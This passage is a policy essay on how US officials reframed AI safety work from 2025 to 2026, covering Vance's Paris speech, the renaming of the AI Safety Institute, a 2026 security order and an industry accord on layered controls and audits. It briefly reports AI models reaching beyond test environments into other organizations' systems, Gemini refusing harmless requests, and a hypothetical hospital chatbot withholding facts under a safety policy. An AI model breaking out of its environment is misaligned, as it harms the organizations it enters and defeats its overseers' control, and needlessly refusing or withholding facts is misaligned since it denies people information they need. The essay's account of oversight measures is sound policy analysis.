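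This is a serious argument against rules that delay useful products, but a weaker one against safety work in general, because a country can build power plants and test models for dangerous abilities at the same time. Vance gave no example of an AI safety rule that had done harm. He criticized two European laws by name, the Digital Services Act (which governs how online platforms handle content) and the General Data Protection Regulation (which governs personal data), but he did not mention the EU's AI Act.

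Vance then said that those pressing governments hardest to regulate were "very often the people who already have an incumbent advantage in the market". The reasoning is that a large company can easily afford compliance costs that could sink a startup. He said that small firms had faced endless legal bills under Europe's privacy law, and that some had blocked European users. He concluded that when a "massive incumbent" asked for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would benefit the public or the company.

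Miles Brundage, who had left a policy job at OpenAI partly so that people would take his views more seriously, replied the same week in *Emergency blog post*. He agreed that governments should guard against industry capture. But he pointed out that large companies were not the only ones warning of serious risks, and that their leaders kept giving such warnings despite having little to gain from them under the new administration. He also cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which he considered well protected from industry influence.

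The incumbents in Paris disagreed. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Whether a rule protects incumbents also depends on whom it covers. Biden's reporting duty, for example, would have burdened the incumbents first. Officials later directed the argument that regulation protects incumbents at Anthropic in particular.

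Vance also linked safety to censorship, as Republicans had done since 2023. He accepted that governments should protect children from online predators, but said that stopping an adult from reading an opinion the government considers misinformation was "something quite different". He then accused governments, businesses and nonprofits of advancing "ahistorical social agendas" through AI, and recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. According to a report carried by Storyfa, his target was Google, whose chief executive was at the summit.

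Those pictures, which many people besides Republicans had laughed at, came from a company's own design choices, and Vance named no rule that had required them. He also did not explain how testing whether a model could help with biological weapons would lead to control over opinions. His concern about such control had some basis in Biden's order, which had listed "misleading" and "unsafe" outputs together.

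On jobs, Vance promised that AI would make workers more productive and better paid and would "never replace human beings". He criticized AI executives who talked about replacing workers, and guaranteed American workers "a seat at the table" in major policy decisions, a phrase Biden's order had also used. Brundage, who had helped build a team on the economic effects of AI, noted that Vance had sided with economic populists over the technology industry's right wing, but warned that there was no plan to achieve the outcome Vance described.

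### The concession near the end

Just before finishing, Vance qualified his argument, saying it "doesn't mean, of course, that all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters" and the focus now had to be on opportunity.

Much of the coverage omitted this line, including the Associated Press report that the Los Angeles Times ran. Sanger (2025), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*, the account that other journalists relied on, wrote that Vance "spent no time" on guardrails against abuse of the technology. Supporters, including the R Street Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce, also left the line out. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, quoted it, as did Kowatek in *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*, who judged that Vance had walked back his position "but only a little".

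Brundage gave the concession more weight. He thought Vance had acknowledged a real problem, which was more than the leaked draft of the summit's own statement had done. He also thought Vance might accept light rules aimed at the most extreme risks, though he admitted that this required "reading between the lines". The speech supports a modest version of this interpretation, since Vance rejected safety as the organizing idea of AI policy without denying that AI could be dangerous. He compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which he had held the day before, as something dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool of liberty in the right ones. But he attached no policy to the concession, and most listeners at home would have heard only the opening line.

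### Which abuses of power Vance named

Much of the speech was about the use of AI to control people. Vance said that "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, and that authoritarian regimes had stolen it to strengthen their military intelligence, collect foreigners' data and spread propaganda. He promised to block them and to protect American chips and AI from "theft and misuse". He warned other countries that buying subsidized equipment from these regimes, such as security cameras and 5G networks, meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He named no country, but Sanger and others understood him to mean China.

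Vance also warned of censorship by European regulators and by "massive players" in the industry that might use AI to "control users' thoughts". Anyone who works against AI-enabled authoritarianism could agree with much of this.

Vance did not discuss how the American government itself might abuse AI. He promised that American AI systems would be free of ideological bias and would never restrict citizens' free speech, but he proposed no outside check on whether that promise was kept and no limit on what federal agencies could do with AI, such as surveillance of Americans. He did not consider that a company or a faction inside a democracy might use AI to take power, as opposed to slanting what people read. He also did not mention terrorists with biological weapons or systems that escape human control, the two dangers that had most occupied the delegates at Bletchley Park.

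### The case for the speech and the case against it

R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* argued that Europe had spent 25 years adding layers of regulation and had produced few leading technology companies. If the United States did the same, it said, autocratic states would supply the world's AI, and privacy, free speech and civil rights would suffer along with American business. It credited Vance with correcting Biden, who it said had frightened people about a technology in which free societies needed to lead.

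Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, made a narrower case. The Chamber wanted AI rules to depend on the level of risk and rely mainly on existing laws, because one comprehensive law would burden low-risk uses. Richards was already worried about state legislatures, which he accused of copying Europe, and asked Congress for a single national strategy.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's case against the summit starts from AI company leaders' forecasts that AI would outperform people at nearly all cognitive tasks within a few years. He argued that a government that takes even part of that seriously should want to know how such systems could fail before they are built, and that no country can manage the danger alone because the effects of an accident or a stolen model would cross borders. He considered a race between the leading countries the most direct path to losing control of AI, since each has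 a reason to cut back on safety to stay ahead. Earlier summits had been a place to slow that race, but leaders used the Paris summit to speed it up.

The two sides were mostly talking about different rules. R Street and the Chamber objected to broad regulation of AI products across the economy, while Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted tests and safeguards for a handful of the most advanced models. He noticed this difference and advised people working on extreme risks to keep that work separate from diversity and other social questions, partly because Vance's program left more room for a narrow approach. R Street's argument about autocracies does not show that testing a few models would make the United States lose its lead. It is also unclear from Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument about a race whether a summit with 100 countries could have stopped one.

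### The delegation and the unsigned statement

The choice of delegates had more practical effect than the speech. The White House sent Lynne Parker of its science office and Sriram Krishnan, its senior policy adviser on AI. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reports, citing anonymous sources, that the White House canceled plans for officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments to attend, including staff of the AI Safety Institute. The United States chaired the international network of such institutes at the time, but the government's testing experts were absent from a meeting where their foreign counterparts were active.

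The summit ended with a "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", which the United States and Britain did not sign. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, including China, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counts 61 signatories, which may include one that joined late, since Macron had let countries sign after the summit closed.

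The American government "declined to set out its reasons" for not signing the summit statement at the time, Law Gazette reported, and other accounts rely on unnamed sources or guesswork. CSIS says the Americans were unhappy with the text's emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that American negotiators had insisted on no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If so, they failed on the last two, which the final text mentions. It does not mention existential risk, but a January 30 draft published in Transformer's *Leaked* had already "barely" touched on AI risks of any kind. American pressure may have contributed to the omission, but the French organizers had shown little wish to include the subject.

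The signatories still used the older vocabulary. They commended the Bletchley Park summit for advancing cooperation on AI safety and called for AI that was "safe, secure and trustworthy", the three adjectives in the title of Biden's order. None of these accounts lists that phrase among the American objections.

The British government said it declined to sign because the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address national security, though it agreed with much of the text, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain thus objected that the statement was too weak on the hard questions, which was nearly the opposite of the reported American complaint. Some observers doubted Britain's explanation. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had called the United States an "unignorable force" during the talks, as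 City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reported, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to identify anything in the text that the government could disagree with. Downing Street insisted, "This isn't about the US", according to The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025). A minister, Twycross (2025), gave the same explanation to a member of the House of Lords five months later.

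### Britain renames its institute

On February 14, three days after Vance's speech, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes him as saying that the institute's work "won't change". The institute would study how AI could help people build chemical and biological weapons, attack computer networks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team for criminal misuse. It would not focus "on bias or freedom of speech".

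Kyle (2025) told Parliament ten days later that the new name fitted the priorities the team had always had. He also cited the warning in Bengio's report that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and called the institute critical to dealing with that danger. Loss of control therefore remained part of the institute's job even though its name no longer included "safety".

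Kyle belonged to a Labour government with no stake in the quarrel between Republicans and Democrats, so his decision is good evidence that politicians outside the American right also found "safety" an awkward word by early 2025, but weaker evidence that they did so independently of Washington. The promise to stay out of bias and free speech addressed the objection Vance had just raised, and Britain wanted to keep working with American companies and officials. Neither Kyle nor Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, gave that as a reason, and Hogarth maintained that the focus had been on security from the start.

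The new name had critics on other grounds. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Birtwistle saw a turn away from safety and toward national security, and the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected to the institute's partnership with the defense ministry's laboratory. But some academics who cared about rights had never liked the word "safety". In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, writing from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, welcomed the move away from "'AI safety' rhetoric", which they associated with existential threats. They thought the word left out social questions, while American conservatives thought it was a covert way of including them.

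Richards cited Britain's renaming of its institute as a sign that other countries agreed with Vance. The Trump administration renamed its own institute in June 2025. The British institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, and its mission, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, is to understand "the risks posed by advanced AI".

### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the next summit and called it the AI Impact Summit. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, led the American delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he approved of the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact" but suspected that it was not "much more than cosmetic", because international meetings on AI still had an "atmosphere of fear". He repeated Vance's argument about incumbents and extended the one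 about censorship. Vance had contrasted safety with opportunity a year earlier, whereas Kratsios presented it as a threat to liberty. "Risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", he argued, served as excuses for central control, and those who pursued them in the name of safety increased the danger of "tyrannical control".

Yet he also told delegates that policies to safeguard the public were necessary to earn people's trust in AI, and announced an initiative on standards for secure AI agents. He said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", but the United States then signed the summit's declaration alongside China, Russia, Iran, Britain and the European Union, as MeriTalk reported. The declaration was voluntary and contained no concrete commitments. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) says the signature suggested that Washington might accept voluntary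 cooperation while opposing formal global institutions.

The Paris signatories had asked for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but those in New Delhi endorsed "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Leading AI companies also made voluntary promises there, which the Indian government named the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported them under the heading "A pair of safety commitments".

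## The renaming of the AI Safety Institute

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute three days after Vance's speech in Paris. The American institute kept its name until June 3, 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was renamed again in autumn 2026. Comparing its tasks under each name shows how much of its work depended on the word "safety".

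### An institute without a statute

The Commerce Department set up the institute inside NIST in November 2023 and announced it at the Bletchley Park summit. According to the EA Crux Project's wiki article *US AI Safety Institute*, it had an initial budget of $10 million, and Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024. The institute also ran a consortium of companies, universities and advocacy groups, which had more than 280 members by the end of 2024. Longterm Wiki lists the institute's goals as advancing the science of AI safety by testing models, spreading good practice through guidelines and tools, and coordinating the people involved. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let the institute test their models before release.

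The Commerce Department founded the institute to do some of the tasks that Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave to NIST. The order itself did not mention the institute, though news reports often state that the order created it, as MeriTalk did in June 2025. NIST's authority to work on AI standards comes from a law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. So when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the institute lost some of its assignments but continued to exist.

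The Future of AI Innovation Act had failed, so no statute protected the institute by name, and a commerce secretary could rename or reorganize it without asking Congress.

### A new agreement for its partners

In early March 2025, before the institute was renamed, NIST sent consortium members a revised cooperative research and development agreement, the contract under which outside scientists work with the institute. Wired first reported the changes in a story reprinted in EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*. The revised agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members. It also dropped the development of tools for "authenticating content and tracking its provenance" and for "labeling synthetic content".

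In their place, NIST asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", which closely follows the wording of Trump's January order on AI. Researchers measure a model's political slant with many of the same methods they use to measure unfair treatment of different groups. The revised agreement kept bias as a subject of research but shifted the priority from unfair treatment of groups to ideological bias.

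Some later accounts made the change sound broader than it was. Biometric Update wrote that NIST had told partner scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives, while Wired described a narrower edit to a list of skills. Under Wired's version, a university lab could still study fairness, but the institute no longer asked for that work. The loss of the provenance tools may have mattered more in practice. Labeling a video as synthetic does not remove it, so the usual Republican objection about censorship hardly applied. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that by April the directive on ideological bias was raising questions about how party priorities might shape research at an agency that had long guarded its apolitical reputation.

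The institute was also losing people, though it is hard to establish how many. Kelly announced in February that she would step down, as NBC News recalled in *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. The same month, GZERO Media's *Trump plans firings at NIST, tasked with overseeing AI* described a reported plan to dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees across NIST. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, so the institute, which was little more than a year old, presumably had many. Fortune (2025) pointed out that gutting the institute would not fit well with Lutnick's statement at his confirmation hearing that NIST had "some of the greatest scientists in the world". By June 10, when NIST (2025) presented the renaming to its advisory committee, the agency had an acting director, and six of the seven leadership changes on its slides were also acting appointments.

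### Lutnick's statement, line by line

The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced in its headline that the institute would become a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" center. This implies that it had been neither, but the statement gives no example of the institute holding back a product or getting the science wrong.

The opening paragraphs are milder. Lutnick planned to "reform" the institute, not close it. Commerce would use its expertise to "evaluate and understand the capabilities" of AI systems and find "vulnerabilities and threats" in systems built "in the U.S. and abroad". The institute's staff were already doing most of this work.

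Lutnick began his own three-sentence statement by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The charge was odd because the institute could not regulate anyone and tested models only with their makers' consent. Until then, Republicans had mostly accused officials of hiding censorship in work on equity and misinformation. Lutnick instead said it was hidden in national security work, the part of the institute's work he was about to keep. He may have meant Biden's reporting requirement for large models, which was based on a defense statute, but that requirement had lapsed in January.

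His second sentence was "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." He had not mentioned any standards, so it is unclear which ones he meant. He may have meant the institute's guidance, which companies had always been free to ignore.

In the third sentence, Lutnick said that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in commercial AI while "ensuring they remain secure to our national security standards". He had described standards as a burden in the previous sentence, but here he treated them as a requirement. He also promised more than CAISI could deliver, since it had no enforcement powers. Asking CAISI to both "evaluate" and "enhance" is a more serious problem, because testers who must also promote an industry have a reason to go easy on its products.

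The six tasks that follow have little to do with these complaints. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy organization that wants more federal AI oversight, praised the center's focus on model evaluation and security vulnerabilities. Its president, Brad Carson, said that lawmakers now had to give the center enough resources and authority, neither of which Commerce had promised. Commerce's statement uses the word "safety" only as part of the old name.

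### The two mandates compared

FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the institute's primary role looked "more or less the same". By contrast, Paulo Carvao (2025) called the new name "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities" in an opinion piece, away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward speed and competitiveness. The table compares the institute's earlier work with the tasks Commerce listed in June 2025.

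| Function | AI Safety Institute | CAISI, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | A core goal | "Unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security | Kept, with a narrower purpose |
| Cyber and biological risks | Covered by its tests | Named, with chemical weapons, as "demonstrable risks" | Kept and made central |
| Voluntary agreements with developers | OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | Kept |
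| Guidelines for industry | On AI safety | On the security of AI systems | Kept, with a narrower subject |
| Foreign models | Not among its three stated goals | Assess adversaries' systems, including for backdoors and foreign influence | Added as a stated task |
| Work abroad | Chaired a network of similar institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign rules and seek US dominance of AI standards | Redirected |
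| Societal harms | Fairness, provenance and labeling, through its partners | None listed | Dropped |

More than the name changed, although the tests that mattered most to people worried about catastrophic risk stayed the same. Carvao was right that priorities changed, but his contrast leaves out how much risk work survived. The purpose of the international work changed most. The institute had helped other governments learn to test models, while CAISI was supposed to protect American companies from foreign rules.

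Commerce told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, which suggests some impatience with hypothetical ones. Its three examples did not include loss of human control over AI, which Biden's order had covered, though the words "such as" before them allowed for other risks.

The outcome is close to the Senate Commerce Committee's July 2024 compromise, which kept the institute but banned equity guidance. The difference is that Lutnick announced the outcome as the end of an era of censorship.

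### CAISI at work

CAISI did test models. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it further work on the science of evaluation and on guidance for agencies, according to the American Institute of Physics. In May 2026 Commerce announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI that allow evaluations before a model's public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in force after the government renegotiated them to reflect the administration's directives. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and the new agreements also supported testing in classified settings, according to Digital Policy Alert. By these measures, CAISI had more access to companies' models than the AI Safety Institute had.

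The public has seen only part of this work. The model assessments NIST has recently listed by name cover two Chinese systems, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. This fits the new task of examining adversaries' models, but Americans can therefore read their government's findings on Chinese products more easily than its findings on the products most of them use. NIST has also listed a joint exercise with the British institute and an agreement to support AI evaluation in federal procurement.

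Leadership was less stable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

In November 2026 an Associated Press investigation, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The sources for this were two former officials who spoke anonymously. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

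The AP also wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking about this in August. But the GLM-5.2 assessment concerns a model released in mid-June, so the center was still assessing models for publication that summer, or had resumed. NIST has since released a draft on how to measure "uplift" (how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something), with public comments open until February 2027, and a document on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. Both are guides to method, and neither includes results for a particular American model, which is what Congress had asked about.

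The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the AP. If the wiki's figure for 2024 is right, the budget has not grown since the institute's first year, although the center now has more tasks and agreements with at least five major developers. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tests, has asked policymakers to increase the center's funding.

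### The security order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added some oversight of AI companies. He had planned to sign an order on May 21 but called it off that day, saying he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days to examine new models before release, and the final text cut this to 30 (GigaLaw, *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*).

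The published text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask whether a model it is building crosses that threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. This early access is meant to let partners such as operators of critical infrastructure find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tool.

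All of this is voluntary, and the order cannot, by its own terms, be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Even so, Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called the order the administration's "most significant step toward federal oversight" of AI.

Biden's reporting duty required companies to provide information about their models, while Trump's order asks for access to the models themselves but lets companies refuse. The new threshold depends on classified tests of what a model can do instead of the computation used to train it. These tests measure danger better but are harder for the public to scrutinize. The 2026 procedure also covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control.

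In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House presented the order as a break with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The order does not mention CAISI or contain the word "safety", though the White House promised the "best and safest tech" in the fact sheet. The agencies in charge only have to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, thought the new procedure might build on CAISI's existing evaluations, and pointed out that the Biden administration had established that testing process.

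### "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" as far as the law permits (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Agencies "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting, according to a passage quoted in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

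The motive seems to have had little to do with safety. Trump had complained in July 2025 that he did not like "anything that's artificial", and he tried out "supreme intelligence" that December. A week before the order, he told the United Nations that "super" was more accurate. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts regard the term as more aspirational than accurate. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but the order also applies "Super Intelligence" to the software that agencies use to detect invasive bullfrogs.

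The testing center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks that Commerce published in June 2025, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of a named laboratory. Little besides the name changed this time, whereas Lutnick's 2025 renaming came with different priorities.

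The new term may itself become politically coded, since Americans who hear an official say "SI" can already make a fair guess about which president the official works for. Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit to match, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the term on an earnings call. During a nationwide halt to flights that November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin reminded a reporter, perhaps as a joke, that "we call it 'SI' around here".

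### Four layers of control

On the day he signed the terminology order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported the two as separate acts. The order governs what federal employees call the technology, and the accord sets out companies' promises about how they will control it. The accord followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had reached beyond test environments, in some cases into other organizations' systems.

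The companies promised four layers of control over their most advanced models, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes each one. They later agreed on dates for each layer at a meeting with the administration on December 3, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
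|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds | Formed by December 31, 2026 |
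| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Each layer is supposed to catch failures in the ones before it. If engineers overlook a dangerous ability, the internal team should notice, and if managers ignore the team, the auditor can tell directors who do not answer to those managers. "Alignment" here means that a model does what its developers intend. Because alignment is in the first layer, loss of control is prominent in a document signed by Trump, although CAISI's task list left it out in 2025.

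The third layer depends heavily on how independent the auditors are, but the companies will hire them. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists had objected that same month that AI safety claims still relied entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they selected. Public companies also choose their financial auditors, but federal rules govern those audits and federal regulators oversee the firms that perform them. The accord has no equivalent rules or oversight, and the administration has not said how it will check compliance.

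Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, which is consistent with both views.

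The administration has also created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In mid-October the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science council on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

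### Whether a new name helps

Since June 2025, Republican officials have kept or added several functions that Biden's officials would have called AI safety. They described model testing as "standards and innovation", early access as "security", and outside audits as part of an accord on "Super Intelligence". An advocate could reasonably conclude that such work is easier to bring back when it isn't called AI safety.

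Events offer a competing explanation. By September 2026, AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and midterm elections were weeks away. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The president therefore had good reason to act, whatever the policy was called. The White House was also willing to use the word "safety" by then. Its December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, said the companies would hire auditors "to monitor model safety".

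The new names also achieved little where the obstacle was something other than the word "safety". The testing center's budget stayed at about $10 million under all three of its names. Republicans objected to the reporting mandate itself, so mandatory reporting did not return. Work on fairness and synthetic content did not return either. The work that did return was voluntary, and most of it concerned national security, which already had few opponents in either party.

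The new name was probably most useful in 2025, before the alarming incidents, when Lutnick had to explain why an administration that had revoked Biden's AI order was keeping an institute created under Biden. By changing the name, he could use one press release to condemn the institute and announce that its tests would continue.

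## The "woke AI" order

On July 23, 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". "Woke AI" is his administration's term for AI models that it says put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy. At the signing he urged American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to NTD's *Trump Releases AI Action Plan, Signs 3 Executive Orders*. The same day he published an AI Action Plan with proposals for more research on controlling AI and more tests for weapons risks.

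### The Gemini images

In February 2024, users of Gemini, Google's chatbot, noticed that it often gave historical figures the wrong race or sex. It drew popes, Vikings, America's founders and German soldiers of 1943 as people of many races and both sexes. On February 22, Google switched off Gemini's ability to draw people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge, explained the next day that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

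Google's tuning addressed a real defect. An image generator learns from pictures on the internet, so a request for "a doctor" may produce mostly white men. Varying the results is reasonable when the user hasn't specified the doctor's appearance, but it produces inaccurate pictures when the request is for historical figures whose appearance is known.

Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), opens with three examples of the problem. In the first, an unnamed model, clearly Gemini, changed the race or sex of "the Pope, the Founding Fathers, and Vikings" in pictures. Another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Users had posted Gemini answers very similar to the last two in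 the same month as the pictures, although the order presents all three as separate cases.

Vance had also cited the Gemini pictures in Paris. By July 2025 they were seventeen months old, and Google had brought the feature back in August 2024. The pictures are good evidence that a developer can distort facts while trying to be inclusive, but weaker evidence that a federal rule was necessary, because public ridicule had made Google act within weeks.

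### What the order requires

Trump's definition of DEI in AI covers four practices: distorting facts about race or sex, discriminating on either ground, manipulating how often races and sexes appear in a model's output, and incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". The first two would trouble almost any buyer. Some of the concepts in the fourth are also subjects of academic research, so a model has to be able to discuss them. Trump called DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI". AI safety researchers usually reserve the term "existential threat" for human extinction.

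Agencies may buy only large language models (LLMs) that developers built in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully. It must put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in its output unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily find them.

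The word "intentionally" limits the second principle. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Caleb Withers points out that a model's behavior often emerges in training without anyone choosing it. A model may lean one way only because the most useful training data does. He expects a growing need for ways to tell such a slant from deliberate steering, which is hard to do from a model's answers alone.

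Each new contract must require the model to comply with both principles. If a vendor breaks the terms, the agency must allow a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then ends the contract for noncompliance, the vendor pays the cost of decommissioning the model. Agencies must also add these terms to existing contracts where practicable.

Trump softened the rule by telling OMB to account for technical limitations, avoid "over-prescription" and make exceptions for national security systems. A vendor can meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's message), its specifications or its test results. Agencies should avoid asking for model weights. The order does not apply to the private market, and Trump wrote that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how models function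 there.

The mandatory rule also does not quite cover the kind of images that inspired it, because it applies to LLMs, which Trump defined as models that generate "natural-language responses". He left OMB to decide when agencies should apply the principles to other kinds of AI.

### One question to a hospital chatbot

Suppose a nurse at a veterans' hospital asks the hospital's chatbot whether race affects a patient's risk of sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. To stop the chatbot from repeating racist claims, its developer trained it to follow a safety policy against generalizing about racial groups. The chatbot replies that every patient is an individual and that comparing races would be inappropriate.

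This answer fails the truth-seeking principle, even though the developer had good intentions. The nurse asked a factual question, and the disease is far more common among Black Americans than among white Americans.

The ideological neutrality principle is harder to apply. The developer chose the policy deliberately, but an official would have to decide whether it reflected an ideological judgment or was just badly written. Even if the official called it ideological, the developer could comply by making the policy readily accessible to the nurse. The answer would still fail the truth-seeking principle after that disclosure, because it would withhold the fact she needed.

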